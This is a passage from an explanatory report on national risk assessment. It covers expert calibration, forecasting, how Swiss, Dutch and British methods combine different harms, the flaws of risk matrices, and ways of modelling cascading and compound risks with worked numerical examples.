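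Researchers can test the experts instead of the estimates. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method in which experts answer questions from their own field to which only the organisers know the answers. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true answer 90 per cent of the time. With 20 questions, about two answers should fall outside a good expert's ranges. If eight do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because someone whose ranges were correct would do that badly only about once in 2,400 tests.

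Cooke's method multiplies each expert's score for this kind of accuracy by a score for informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert who scores 0.4 for accuracy and 1 for informativeness gets a weight of 0.4. Another who scores 0.1 and 2 gets 0.2, and so has half as much influence on the group's answer. The organisers can ignore anyone whose accuracy score falls below a threshold, however precise or eminent that person is.

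In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies. They set the weights using some of the questions and checked the results on the others. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that combined accuracy and informativeness. The advantage came from the narrower ranges that performance weighting produced, and equal weights did better on accuracy alone.

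For a national assessment, the evidence for testing experts is stronger than the evidence for any particular way of weighting their estimates. A Swiss workshop could use test questions to find out which experts give ranges that are far too narrow. Suitable questions would be hard to write, because someone who accurately estimates the length of ordinary power cuts may have no special skill at estimating the chance of a national blackout.

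Forecasting tournaments test how well people predict events. In tournaments for American intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015, some people were consistently much more accurate than others on political and economic questions, most of which had answers within about a year. Researchers called the most accurate people superforecasters.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about much rarer events. The superforecasters' median estimate was a 9 per cent chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the median among specialists in the relevant risks was 20 per cent. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did little to narrow the gap between their estimates.

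The institute published a check of the tournament's short-term forecasts in 2025. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, so the results gave no good reason to trust one group over the other on catastrophes. Both had underestimated how fast artificial intelligence would progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6 per cent.

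Forecasts of rare disasters are hard to check by waiting to see whether the disasters happen. Suppose one forecaster puts a disaster's yearly chance at 0.2 per cent and another at 1 per cent. Ten years without the disaster have a 98 per cent chance if the lower figure is right and a 90 per cent chance if the higher one is, so a decade without it is only weak evidence for the lower figure. Checking a group's forecasts of many different events is a better test. If the group gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 500 unrelated events, about five should happen. If 15 do, the group has probably been setting its low likelihoods too low, though this wouldn't show which of the other 485 forecasts were wrong.

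## How are deaths, money, lost services and lost trust put on one scale?

A strong earthquake may kill a thousand people, while a long failure of the water supply may kill few but leave millions without water. Even if a government knows how likely each is, it can't rank them until it decides how many days without water are as bad as one death. Swiss officials decide this by giving each kind of harm a price. Dutch analysts score each kind of harm and weight the scores, while British officials base the overall score on the most severe consequences.

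### Switzerland: a price for each kind of harm

The Federal Office for Civil Protection describes the harm in each scenario with 12 indicators, which it chose partly by looking at what the Swiss constitution protects. Eight of them have a unit and a price, which the office calls a marginal cost:

| Indicator | Unit | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | one person | CHF 7.4 million |
| Injuries and illnesses | one life-threatening case | CHF 500,000 |
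| People needing assistance | one person for one day | CHF 250 |
| Damage to ecosystems | one square kilometre for one year | CHF 330,000 |
| Property losses and response costs | one franc | CHF 1 |
| Lost economic output | one franc | CHF 1 |
| Interrupted supplies | one person without an essential good for one day | CHF 500 |
| Disrupted public order | one person for one day | CHF 500 |
| Violation of Swiss territory | none | set by class |
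| Damage to cultural heritage | none | set by class |
| Damage to Switzerland's reputation | none | set by class |
| Lost confidence in government | none | set by class |

Each price is roughly what society would pay to avoid one more unit of harm. For deaths, it comes from research on what people would pay to reduce their own risk slightly. If each of 100,000 people would pay CHF 74 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay CHF 7.4 million to prevent one death on average. The office adopted this figure in its 2025 edition, up from CHF 6.2 million. Lost labour and consumer spending account for CHF 2.4 million of it.

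The method values a serious injury at CHF 50,000, a tenth of the value for a life-threatening one, and a minor injury at CHF 1,500. A day without drinking water, food or emergency medical care counts as CHF 500 per person, a day without electricity or telephones as CHF 50, and a day without trains as CHF 5. The office admits that these daily values have no scientific basis and that it developed them while using the method. The low value for electricity covers only the loss of power itself. If a power cut also stopped the water supply, experts would add the lost water at the full rate, and they count lost production separately.

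Experts count someone who dies of an injury among the deaths but not the injuries, to avoid counting the same harm twice. They also subtract harm that would have happened anyway, so the death toll of a heatwave excludes people who would have died of dehydration in an ordinary summer.

Suppose an earthquake kills 1,000 people, puts the lives of 5,000 others in danger, leaves a million people without drinking water for ten days and does CHF 2 billion of damage to property:

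| Harm | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1,000 × CHF 7.4 million | CHF 7.4 billion |
| Life-threatening injuries | 5,000 × CHF 500,000 | CHF 2.5 billion |
| Person-days without drinking water | 10 million × CHF 500 | CHF 5.0 billion |
| Property | | CHF 2.0 billion |
| Total | | CHF 16.9 billion |

If this earthquake happens once in a century on average, its total loss of CHF 16.9 billion works out to an expected annual loss of CHF 169 million. Property damage and the economic part of the price put on deaths make up CHF 4.4 billion of the total. The other CHF 12.5 billion represents harm that has no market price.

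Now compare the earthquake with an equally likely failure of the water supply. It kills 100 people, puts the lives of 500 in danger, leaves 2.8 million people without drinking water for ten days and does CHF 1 billion of damage. Changing a single price can reverse the order:

| Prices | Earthquake | Water failure |
|---|---|---|
| Current prices | CHF 16.9 billion | CHF 16.0 billion |
| Price of a death CHF 6.2 million, as before 2025 | CHF 15.7 billion | CHF 15.9 billion |
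| Price of a day without water CHF 600 | CHF 17.9 billion | CHF 18.8 billion |

The office's own revision of the price of a death would alone have moved the earthquake above the water failure. But the two would almost overlap on the Swiss diagram, which has logarithmic axes, so an official would see two risks of about the same size. Prices matter less when one disaster does ten times as much harm as the other. The office still warns that they can have a crucial effect on the total and need regular checking.

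### How lost trust gets a price

Experts use written descriptions to sort a loss of confidence in government into one of eight classes. In the lowest class, people lose some confidence for a few days, perhaps after very critical press coverage. In the highest, the loss is severe and possibly permanent, and vigilante groups may form. The scale for damage to the country's reputation runs from a few days of bad press abroad to lasting political isolation or boycotts.

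The office then gives each class the same value as the corresponding class of property damage:

| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in CHF | 27 million | 87 million | 270 million | 870 million | 2.7 billion | 8.7 billion | 27 billion | 87 billion |

Each value is roughly the geometric mean of the class's limits. For example, the sixth class of property damage runs from CHF 5 billion to CHF 15 billion, and the geometric mean of those limits is √(5 × 15), or about CHF 8.7 billion.

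The classes for deaths line up with those for property damage because each death is given a price. The lowest class has an upper limit of ten deaths on one scale and CHF 50 million on the other, and ten deaths at CHF 5 million each (the price without its economic part) come to CHF 50 million. Lost trust has no such price, and the office simply treats its sixth class as being as bad as the sixth class of property damage.

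The earthquake could also damage trust if people blame the government for a slow rescue. If the experts choose the sixth class, with weeks of nationwide demonstrations and long strikes, they add CHF 8.7 billion, as much as about 1,200 deaths. If they choose the seventh, with general strikes and damage to trust that lasts for months, they add CHF 27 billion. The difference of CHF 18.3 billion is larger than all the other harm from the earthquake. Two careful experts could easily disagree by one class, and no measurement would show which was right.

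Some of the values are also hard to defend. If another country permanently occupied a significant part of Switzerland, the violation of territory would count as a loss of CHF 87 billion, equivalent to about 11,800 deaths. Few people would accept that as the full value of the country's loss, even with deaths and damage counted separately.

Leaving out lost trust would value it at zero, which wouldn't solve the problem. The office publishes the class for each of the 12 indicators as well as the total, so a reader who thinks the value for lost trust is absurd can see how much it contributed and ignore that contribution.

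### The Netherlands: weighted scores

A government can also combine harms without giving each one a price in money. The Dutch interior ministry's guide from 2009, *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities*, uses ten criteria, grouped under five interests that the government considers vital:

| Vital interest | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Territorial security | encroachment on Dutch territory; harm to the country's international position |
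| Physical safety | deaths; serious injuries and chronic illness; physical suffering from a lack of basic necessities |
| Economic security | costs and harm to the economy |
| Ecological security | long-term damage to nature and the environment |
| Social and political stability | disruption of everyday life; violation of the democratic system; social unrest and psychological impact |

The current method uses six interests, according to RIVM, the Dutch public health institute. ANV, the network of research institutes and government agencies that carries out the assessment, says in its *Dutch National Risk Assessment 2022* (2023) that the results can inform the national security strategy.

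Weighted scoring has a simple formula. Analysts score the scenario on each criterion, turn the score into a number v, multiply it by the criterion's weight w, and add up the results:

Impact = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₀v₁₀

The weights add up to 1. Giving everything equal weight sounds neutral, but there is more than one way to do it. Suppose analysts use the numbers 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81, where 81 stands for catastrophic harm, and compare an epidemic with a banking collapse:

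| Criterion | Epidemic | Banking collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 81 | 0 |
| Serious injuries and chronic illness | 81 | 0 |
| Costs and harm to the economy | 27 | 81 |
| Disruption of everyday life | 27 | 27 |
| Social unrest and psychological impact | 0 | 27 |
| International position | 0 | 27 |
| **Impact if the ten criteria have equal weight** | **21.6** | **16.2** |
| **Impact if the five interests have equal weight** | **18.0** | **22.5** |

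If the criteria have equal weight, physical safety gets 30 per cent of the total and the economy 10 per cent, because physical safety has three criteria and the economy has one. If the interests have equal weight, each gets 20 per cent, and the banking collapse moves above the epidemic. Whoever split physical safety into three criteria therefore influenced the ranking, perhaps without meaning to.

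The ranking of scenarios also depends on the number assigned to each level of harm. On this scale, catastrophic harm on one criterion scores 81, while middling harm on four criteria scores 4 × 9 = 36. If analysts numbered the levels 1 to 5 instead, the same scenarios would score 5 and 4 × 3 = 12, and their order would reverse.

A sensitivity test can show whether such choices change the ranking, and the 2009 guide has a section on sensitivity. If a scenario stays near the top under every reasonable set of weights, people who disagree about the weights can still agree to prepare for it. The epidemic and the banking collapse would fail this test. Better data on viruses or banks wouldn't help, because the disagreement is about how much lives and money matter.

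In *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment?* (2013), the psychologist Charles Vlek criticised the Dutch method's evaluation of impact as rigid and objected that it forced very different scenarios into one comparison. Vlek also thought the rules for deciding which risks were acceptable were unclear, and recommended that outsiders review the main parts of the assessment.

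Erik Pruyt, Diederik Wijnmalen and M. Bökkerink replied in the same journal later that year. Two of them had helped to set out the method's aims in an earlier paper. *National Risk Assessment in The Netherlands* (Wijnmalen and Pruyt, 2009) described the method as a way to classify potential threats and hazards, which is a more modest aim than ranking them exactly. In the example, 18.0 and 22.5 are close enough that a sensible analyst would put both scenarios in the same broad class, whichever weights were right.

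This makes Vlek's objection to the weights less serious, but it doesn't answer the objection to comparing such different scenarios. A government with money for only one of two programmes has to compare the two risks, with or without analysts' help, even if both are in the same class. Analysts can help most by showing the scores on each criterion, so that ministers can see they are choosing between preventing deaths and protecting the economy.

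### Britain: the most severe consequences

British officials score each of the seven dimensions of impact from 0 to 5. When the government described its method for the 2023 and 2025 registers, it said only that officials "combined" these scores. In 2026 it explained that the overall score is "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven, but it has not published a formula.

The published thresholds for deaths and economic cost imply an exchange rate between the two:

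| Boundary between scores | Deaths | Economic cost | Cost per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 8 | £10 million | £1.25 million |
| 2 and 3 | 40 | £100 million | £2.5 million |
| 3 and 4 | 200 | £1 billion | £5 million |
| 4 and 5 | 1,000 | £10 billion | £10 million |

The government doesn't describe the figures in the last column as prices, but they follow if a score of 4 for deaths is as bad as a score of 4 for cost, and likewise for the other scores. A death counts for eight times as much money at the top of the scale as at the bottom, because the limits for deaths rise fivefold with each score and those for cost rise tenfold. Probably no one chose this on purpose, and it is harder to notice because the prices aren't stated.

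If officials took the highest of the seven scores, they would not need weights, and low scores in other dimensions could not hide a catastrophe in one. A disaster that scores 5 for essential services and 0 for everything else would average 0.7 and look trivial, but its highest score is 5. This kind of rule probably raised the overall score for the loss of drinking water to 5 in 2026.

Taking the highest score has drawbacks too. A disaster that scored 5 in all seven dimensions would do far more harm than one that scored 5 in only one, but both would get the same overall score. Mistakes also push the result upwards. Suppose a risk deserves a 3 in every dimension, and each panel has a 10 per cent chance of giving it a 4 by mistake. The chance that at least one panel does so, raising the overall score to 4, is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 per cent. And if the highest score is for lost services, a vaccine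 that halved the number of deaths would not change the overall score.

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) instead averages its scores for direct harm to health, pressure on health and social care, and wider social and economic effects. Its top class for deaths also starts at 5,001, while the national assessment's starts at 1,001. An outbreak that killed 3,000 people would therefore score 5 for deaths in the national assessment and 4 in the agency's. The agency acknowledges that the two assessments can give slightly different final scores to the same scenario. A hospital manager who has both documents should compare the descriptions of the harm rather than the scores.

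### When a risk matrix gives the wrong order

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a risk matrix can rank risks in the wrong order even when every score is correct.

The British thresholds are enough to show how. Consider two accidents that do no harm except for killing people:

| | Chance in five years | Deaths | Likelihood score | Impact score | Expected deaths |
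|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | 4.9% | 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 49 |
| Ship sinking | 5.1% | 201 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

The sinking looks worse on the matrix because it has a higher likelihood score and the same impact score. But the expected number of deaths is almost five times as high for the explosion. The matrix hides this because it gives 4.9 and 5.1 per cent different likelihood scores, but gives 201 and 1,000 deaths the same impact score.

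Cox also proved that a matrix can do worse than a coin toss. Take a simple matrix on which likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, with a dividing line at 0.5 on each axis. A risk is "low" if both values are below 0.5, "high" if both are above it, and "medium" otherwise. Now suppose that severe events are rarer, so that likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75:

| Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Likelihood × severity |
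|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | medium | 0.065 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | low | 0.135 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | low | 0.140 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | medium | 0.090 |

Every "low" risk on this line is larger than every "medium" one. If p is the likelihood, the size of the risk is p(0.75 − p). This is largest when p is 0.375, in the middle of the "low" range, and falls below 0.125 outside that range. An official who gave priority to "medium" risks over "low" ones would be wrong every time, and would do better by tossing a coin, which would be right half the time.

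The condition behind this proof is realistic for national risks, since severe disasters are usually rarer than mild ones. For example, none of the six catastrophic risks on the 2026 British matrix has the highest likelihood score.

People who use matrices can reply that they don't use them for calculation. The Cabinet Office describes the British matrix as a way to compare risks visually and inform contingency planning. The matrix also shows the uncertainty around individual risks and uses logarithmic scales, which limit the errors. For deaths, one step on either axis multiplies the expected number by about five, so a reader can add the two scores to compare risks. If one risk's total is at least two points higher than another's, it has more expected deaths. If the totals differ by one point, the order may be wrong, but by no more than a factor of five. Risks with the same total can differ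 up to 25-fold.

This protection doesn't apply at the ends of the scales. A disaster that killed 1,001 people and one that killed 200,000 would both score 5. Switzerland avoids the problem for accidents and natural hazards by plotting the estimated damage and frequency rather than their classes, so two risks in the same class can appear in different places.

The reply is reasonable if officials use the matrix to choose which scenarios to plan for, because a factor of five is often smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. The reply fails if they use the matrix to divide up money, because it shows how large each risk is but not how much spending would reduce it. Suppose one risk has a 2 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people, or 200 expected deaths, and another has a 20 per cent chance of killing 100, or 20 expected deaths. If €10 million would reduce the first risk by 1 per cent or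 the second by half, it would save two lives on average if spent on the first and ten if spent on the second.

### One disaster or a thousand accidents

Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection puts the same price on each death, however many people die. A disaster that kills 1,000 people therefore counts the same as 1,000 accidents that kill one person each, with the deaths priced at CHF 7.4 billion in both cases. Many people think the disaster is worse. The office calls this risk aversion towards major events and describes it as a social norm that readers must take into account when they interpret the results.

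Governments could build this aversion into the calculation by raising the number of deaths to a power. With an exponent of 1, a disaster with 1,000 deaths counts as much as 1,000 separate deaths. With an exponent of 1.2, it counts as much as about 4,000 (1,000^1.2). Dutch safety guidance for chemical plants long used the equivalent of an exponent of 2, which meant that an accident killing ten times as many people had to be a hundred times less likely.

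The best reason for extra weight is that a disaster can cause harm that separate accidents don't. A thousand people injured on one day may overwhelm the hospitals, so some die who would have survived the same injuries in an ordinary week. A village that loses most of its adults may never recover. But Swiss experts already count the extra deaths, the lost services and the damage to trust. If they also multiplied the deaths by four, they would count much of this harm twice.

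Giving extra weight to deaths in disasters also leads to more deaths overall when money is limited. Suppose a government can pay for either road barriers that would prevent ten deaths a year or a dam repair that would prevent an average of five a year by making a rare disaster less likely. If each death in a disaster counts as four, the repair scores 20 and the barriers score 10, so the government repairs the dam. On average, five more people die each year than if it had bought the barriers.

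The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that fairness can also conflict with avoiding disasters. If one of two workers has a 20 per cent chance of dying in a job and the other has no risk, giving each an independent 10 per cent risk would be fairer, and the expected number of deaths would still be 0.2. But the chance that both die would rise from zero to 1 per cent. A government that spreads risks more evenly may therefore make it more likely that several people will die together.

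The case for counting every death equally, however many people die in a disaster, is stronger when the assessment records the disaster's other harm separately. Giving extra weight to deaths in larger disasters makes more sense when the assessment does not do this, or when the losses are so large that the country might not recover. The price put on a death comes from what people would pay to avoid small changes in risk, so it is a poor guide to the value of preventing the death of a tenth of the population.

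### Who should choose the weights?

Experts are the right people to estimate how many homes would lose water, but technical knowledge doesn't qualify them to decide how many days without water are as bad as one death. Yet experts have made many of these choices, and Vlek warned that expert-led assessments could pre-empt decisions that belong to politicians.

Another way to set the price is to survey people about what they would pay for safety. This bases the price on the preferences of those at risk, but rich people can pay more than poor people, so governments usually use one price for everyone, as Switzerland does for deaths. Surveys work less well for harms that people find hard to imagine. Someone may have a sensible opinion about what to pay for a safer car, but no idea what they would pay to avoid a small chance that Switzerland loses its reputation abroad.

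Elected politicians have the best claim to choose the weights, because voters can remove them. But a minister who saw the ranking first could look for weights that moved an embarrassing risk down the list. Parliament could reduce this danger by approving the weights before the experts score any scenarios, and by requiring the government to publish the ranking under several other sets of weights. Parliament would not need to approve every detail, because some matter much less than others. In the Swiss example, raising the price of a minor injury from CHF 1,500 to CHF 3,000 would change nothing, while moving lost trust up by one class would more than double the earthquake's original total of CHF 16.9 billion.

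## How can interactions between risks be modelled?

Scoring the likelihood and impact of each risk does not show how the risks affect each other. Analysts can estimate these effects in several ways. The simplest is a table that experts fill in, and the most demanding is a computer simulation of a country's power lines, pipes and roads. The right method depends largely on the kind of interaction.

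### Kinds of interaction

| Interaction | Example | What analysts have to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One event triggers another | An earthquake breaks a tank at a chemical plant and releases toxic gas | The chance of a release, given the earthquake |
| One event makes another likelier or worse | A drought dries out a forest, so a spark starts a larger fire | How much the drought changes the chance and size of fires |
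| Two events share a cause | A storm pushes the sea inland while its rain fills the rivers | How often the sea and the rivers are high together |
| One event strikes during recovery from another | A hurricane hits a town that is still repairing its roofs | How long repairs take, and how vulnerable the town is until then |
| A failure spreads through infrastructure | A power cut stops the water pumps, and hospitals run dry | Which services need which others, and how long each can manage alone |

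In *Reviewing and quantifying the interactions of natural hazards* (2014), the geoscientists Joel Gill and Bruce Malamud distinguished between one hazard triggering another and one hazard making another more likely. The difference affects planning. An earthquake can trigger a landslide within seconds, so rescuers need to prepare for both at once. A wildfire that strips a hillside of vegetation makes landslides more likely for years, which leaves time to stabilise the slope or move people away.

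Climate scientists use the wider term "compound event". *A typology of compound weather and climate events* (Zscheischler et al., 2020) divides these into four groups. In the first, earlier conditions make weather more harmful, as when rain falls on soaked ground. In the second, several hazards arrive together. In the third, hazards follow each other in one place. Hurricanes Eta and Iota, for example, struck the same stretch of Nicaragua's coast 13 days apart in November 2020. In the fourth, hazards hit several regions at once, which matters to a country that relies on its neighbours for help.

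Both classifications mainly concern natural hazards. Gianluca Pescaroli and David Alexander paid more attention to society in *Understanding Compound, Interconnected, Interacting, and Cascading Risks* (2018). In their account, a cascade escalates through weak points in infrastructure and social systems, so the final harm may depend little on the size of the first event. The risk catalogue of Latvia's crisis management centre (Krīzes vadības centrs), *Latvijas Nacionālais risku katalogs* (2026), adds a "social cascade", in which disinformation during a pandemic or war causes a panic worse than the original event.

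People's responses to risks can also do harm. Nicholas Simpson and colleagues (2021) therefore treated responses as a separate source of risk in *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment*, alongside hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For example, the 2021 blackouts in Texas saved the grid but cut off electricity to gas wells.

One disaster can involve several of these interactions. In March 2011 an earthquake off Japan triggered a tsunami. The earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the grid, and the tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators. An analyst who considered only triggering would have linked the earthquake to the tsunami but could have missed the more important fact that one earthquake could disable both power supplies.

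Accidents in which a natural hazard damages a factory or chemical store are called Natech accidents. According to *Dealing with cascading multi-hazard risks in national risk assessment*, national assessments don't consider them systematically. Seismologists or hydrologists study the hazard and engineers study the plant, so neither group covers the whole accident.

### Interaction matrices

An interaction matrix has a row and a column for every risk. For each cell, experts judge how the risk in the row would affect the risk in the column. They can record their judgement as a yes or no, a score or a probability.

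Gill and Malamud compared 21 natural hazards in this way, using a matrix of 441 cells that includes those for a hazard setting off another of its own kind. They identified 90 interactions. The matrix is useful to a government that is just starting, because it shows which experts need to talk to each other. It doesn't show how often an earthquake in a particular valley would cause a landslide.

*Aggregation operators for the measurement of systemic risk* (2014) uses a matrix to model financial risk in Europe, covering the wider economy, financial markets, banks and other financial institutions. Experts first estimated how likely each was to get into trouble, ignoring the damage this would do. They then estimated how badly trouble in one would affect each of the others, ignoring how likely the trouble was. Separating these questions is sensible because people easily let an event's severity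 influence their estimate of its likelihood.

The experts also stated how confident they were, and the more confident ones had more influence on the average. If one expert scored a link 0.2 with a confidence of 1 and another scored it 0.8 with a confidence of 3, the weighted average would be (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3) / 4, or 0.65. But confident experts are not always accurate, which test questions like Roger Cooke's would reveal.

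Latvia condenses each row of its matrix into a single number. Krīzes vadības centrs gives every risk a cascade score from 1, for effects that stay local, to 5, for effects that could overwhelm the country. It then calculates an adjusted risk:

Adjusted risk = risk × (1 + 0.1(V − 3) + 0.1(C − 3) + 0.05(U − 2))

V is the country's vulnerability and C is the cascade score, both scored from 1 to 5. U is the uncertainty of the assessment, scored from 1 to 3. A solar storm has a basic risk of 4.0, a vulnerability of 4 and a cascade score of 5. Its adjusted risk is 5.4, which implies an uncertainty score of 3.

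The formula is easy to use, but the cascade score has little effect. If the other two scores are in the middle of their ranges, a risk that could paralyse the country gets 1.5 times the adjustment of one that affects nothing else. No evidence shows that 1.5 is the right number. The score also applies only to the risk that causes the harm, so the formula doesn't treat a power failure as more likely even though it appears as a consequence in the cascades of at least 12 other Latvian risks. The centre describes the cascade scores as expert judgements and doesn't use the adjusted risk to change a risk's official priority. It plans to introduce quantitative modelling with two universities in the next version of the catalogue.

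Researchers can also turn a matrix into a simulation. *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (2013) reports one million simulations of a network of global risks. Each began with one active risk and ran for 50,000 steps, and other risks could become active only if a linked risk activated them. The chance that a cascade was still going fell exponentially, so if half lasted a given number of steps, about a quarter would last twice as long.

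*Evolution of the Global Risk Network Mean-Field Stability Point* (2017) measures one risk's influence on another by switching the first off in the model and counting how much less often the second becomes active. Between the 2013 and 2017 versions of the network, the influence of economic risks fell sharply, while that of technological risks grew. The method is good for finding risks that matter mainly through their effects on others. But categories such as "illicit trade" and "migration" are so broad that the results are hard to use in a plan for a particular country.

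### Event trees and Bayesian networks

An event tree starts with one event and splits at each later step. After a power failure, for example, the telephones either work or fail, and in each case the water supply either continues or stops. Analysts give each outcome at a split a probability, then multiply the probabilities along a path to find the chance of reaching its end. If three services could each work or fail after the first event, the tree has eight endings. With 20 services, it has more than a million.

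A Bayesian network avoids most of this work. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each effect. Stolze's thesis on the two methods describes them as closely related, but a Bayesian network needs fewer probabilities because many events don't affect each other directly. A complete table for 20 services that can each work or fail needs 1,048,575 probabilities. If each service depends directly on at most two others, the network needs no more than 80.

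The following network represents a national power failure lasting several days. The UK government notes that most power cuts are short and local but that longer ones over a wider area are possible. Suppose that the chance of a national failure within five years is 1 per cent. Telecommunications fail in 80 per cent of such power failures, when the batteries at phone masts run out, and otherwise have a 1 per cent chance of failing within the period. Water and transport depend on both power and telecommunications, because operators monitor pumps and control trains remotely. All of these numbers are invented:

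| Situation | Chance that water fails | Chance that transport fails |
|---|---|---|
| Power and telecommunications both fail | 60% | 90% |
| Only power fails | 30% | 70% |
| Only telecommunications fail | 5% | 20% |
| Neither fails | 0.5% | 2% |

To find the chance that water fails, we multiply the chance of each situation by the chance of losing water in it:

0.008 × 0.6 + 0.002 × 0.3 + 0.0099 × 0.05 + 0.9801 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0108

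The same calculation gives 1.8 per cent for telecommunications and 3.0 per cent for transport. The chance that all three fail together is 0.008 × 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.0099 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.44 per cent. Multiplying the three individual failure probabilities would give about 0.0006 per cent, which is 760 times too low.

Analysts can also reason backwards. If the water has failed, the chance that there has been a national power failure is 0.0054 / 0.0108, or 50 per cent, even though such a failure had only a 1 per cent chance to begin with. CISA's *Bayesian Network Analysis*, a summary by the American agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, gives this kind of reasoning, from an event to its likely causes, as the method's purpose. For a national assessment, the more useful feature is that officials can compare measures before paying for them. Suppose they could either halve the chance that telecommunications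 fail in a power cut, by buying larger batteries, or halve the chance that water fails, by buying generators for the pumps:

| Measure | Chance of losing water in a power failure | Chance of losing all three services | Average number of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 43% | 2.20 |
| Batteries for telecommunications | 42% | 22% | 1.60 |
| Generators for water pumps | 27% | 22% | 1.93 |

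A water company would choose the generators. Someone responsible for all three services would probably choose the batteries, because working telephones also help keep water and transport running. Someone who assessed each service separately would miss this benefit.

The result is accurate only if the network's structure is. In this network, water and transport fail independently once we know whether power and telecommunications have failed. In reality, lorries may have to deliver fuel to the water pumps' generators. A transport failure would then make a water failure more likely, and the network would need an arrow from transport to water. The network also treats each service as either working or not, although six hours without water is very different from six days.

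Loops are harder to add because a Bayesian network can't contain a chain of arrows that leads back to where it started. For example, engineers need telecommunications to restart a power grid, but telecommunications need power from the grid. Analysts model such loops by making a copy of the network for each day, so that power on Monday affects telephones on Monday, which affect power on Tuesday. The number of probabilities that experts must supply can then grow quickly.

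Uncertainty about the first event often matters most. If telecommunications failed in 50 to 95 per cent of power failures, the chance of losing all three services would range from 0.28 to 0.52 per cent. If instead the chance of the power failure ranged from 0.2 to 1 per cent, a single band on the British scale, the chance of losing all three would range from 0.10 to 0.44 per cent.

*A Data-Driven Probabilistic Framework for Cascading Urban Risk Analysis Using Bayesian Networks* (2025) applies Bayesian networks to cities, with variables that include water quality, weather, infrastructure and health. Its main finding is that cascading failures are more likely when several of these are under moderate stress at once than when one is in an extreme state. This is plausible, since a hospital with few free beds can cope with either a heatwave or slow ambulances more easily than with both. It also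 challenges national assessments, which choose severe scenarios for each risk and may never consider several moderate ones together. But the finding describes the model's probability tables, so it still needs testing against actual city-wide failures.

Engineers have used trees for decades to assess nuclear plants, where predictions can be checked against real accidents. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) compared the losses predicted by such analyses with recorded losses and found the predictions significantly too low. They attribute part of the difficulty to connected networks and cascades, which are hard to include even in the best analyses. A tree contains only the branches that somebody thought of, so omissions tend to make a system look safer than it is. Sornette and colleagues recommend keeping the method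 and improving it with data from incidents and near misses.

### Floods with more than one source

Coastal towns can flood from the sea, from rivers and from rain. Hydrologists usually have measurements of all three, so they can estimate how the three are linked from data instead of asking experts.

They first work out how often each source exceeds a given level. They then fit a copula, a formula for how strongly the sources go together, and use it to calculate how often several are high at once. For a surge and a rainfall, with chances u and v of staying below their danger levels in a year, the chance that both exceed those levels is

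P(both) = 1 − u − v + C(u, v)

where C is the copula. It gives the chance that both stay below. Finally, the hydrologists feed the combinations into a model of the river and the coast to find out how deep the water would be.

Suppose the surge and the rainfall each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of exceeding their danger levels. If they are independent, C is 0.99 × 0.99, and both exceed those levels in the same year once in 10,000 years on average. Now suppose they are linked, so that for any two years picked at random, the year with the higher surge has a 75 per cent chance of also having the heavier rain. Under one common copula, the Gumbel, both then exceed their danger levels about once in 170 years, and under another, the Gaussian, about once in 370 years.

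Both formulas fit the 75 per cent figure equally well, but the Gumbel formula assumes that the link stays strong in the most extreme years. Forty years of measurements contain too few extreme years to show which is right. The two answers are far closer to each other than to 10,000 years, so most of the improvement comes from recognising the link at all.

Hydrologists also have to estimate the link separately for each place. Liu and Bensi's results for Korean typhoons imply that in roughly 43 per cent of the years when the surge at Wando exceeds its ten-year level, the wind and rain exceed theirs too, compared with about 9 per cent at Busan.

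Where weather records are short, researchers can use simulations. In January 2012, part of the northern Netherlands nearly flooded because high sea levels stopped water draining from the land after heavy rain, although neither the sea level nor the rain was exceptional. *Analysis of a compounding surge and precipitation event in the Netherlands* (van den Hurk et al., 2015) used 800 years of simulated weather to study this combination. The researchers compared the simulated data with a shuffled version, in which any link between sea level and rain was broken, and found that high sea levels and heavy rain occur together there more often than chance would produce. This method works well for weather because the physics is known, but researchers could not simulate centuries of cyberattacks in a comparable way.

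### Industries that depend on each other

Economists measure how industries depend on each other with input-output tables, which national statistics offices publish. A table shows, for example, how much electricity the steel industry buys and how much steel the car industry buys. Yacov Haimes and Pu Jiang adapted this approach to disasters in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures* (2001). In later versions of their model, the central equation is

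q = Aq + c, which gives q = (I − A)⁻¹c

Here q lists the share of normal output that each industry loses, and c lists the shares that the disaster destroys directly. Each entry in the matrix A is the share of output that one industry loses for each unit of output lost in another, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose a disaster cuts electricity output by 20 per cent. Telecommunications lose 0.6 of whatever share electricity loses. Water loses 0.5 of electricity's share and 0.1 of telecommunications' share. Electricity, in turn, loses 0.1 of telecommunications' share, because grid operators need to communicate. Solving the equations gives these losses:

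| Industry | Direct loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 20% | 21.3% |
| Telecommunications | 0% | 12.8% |
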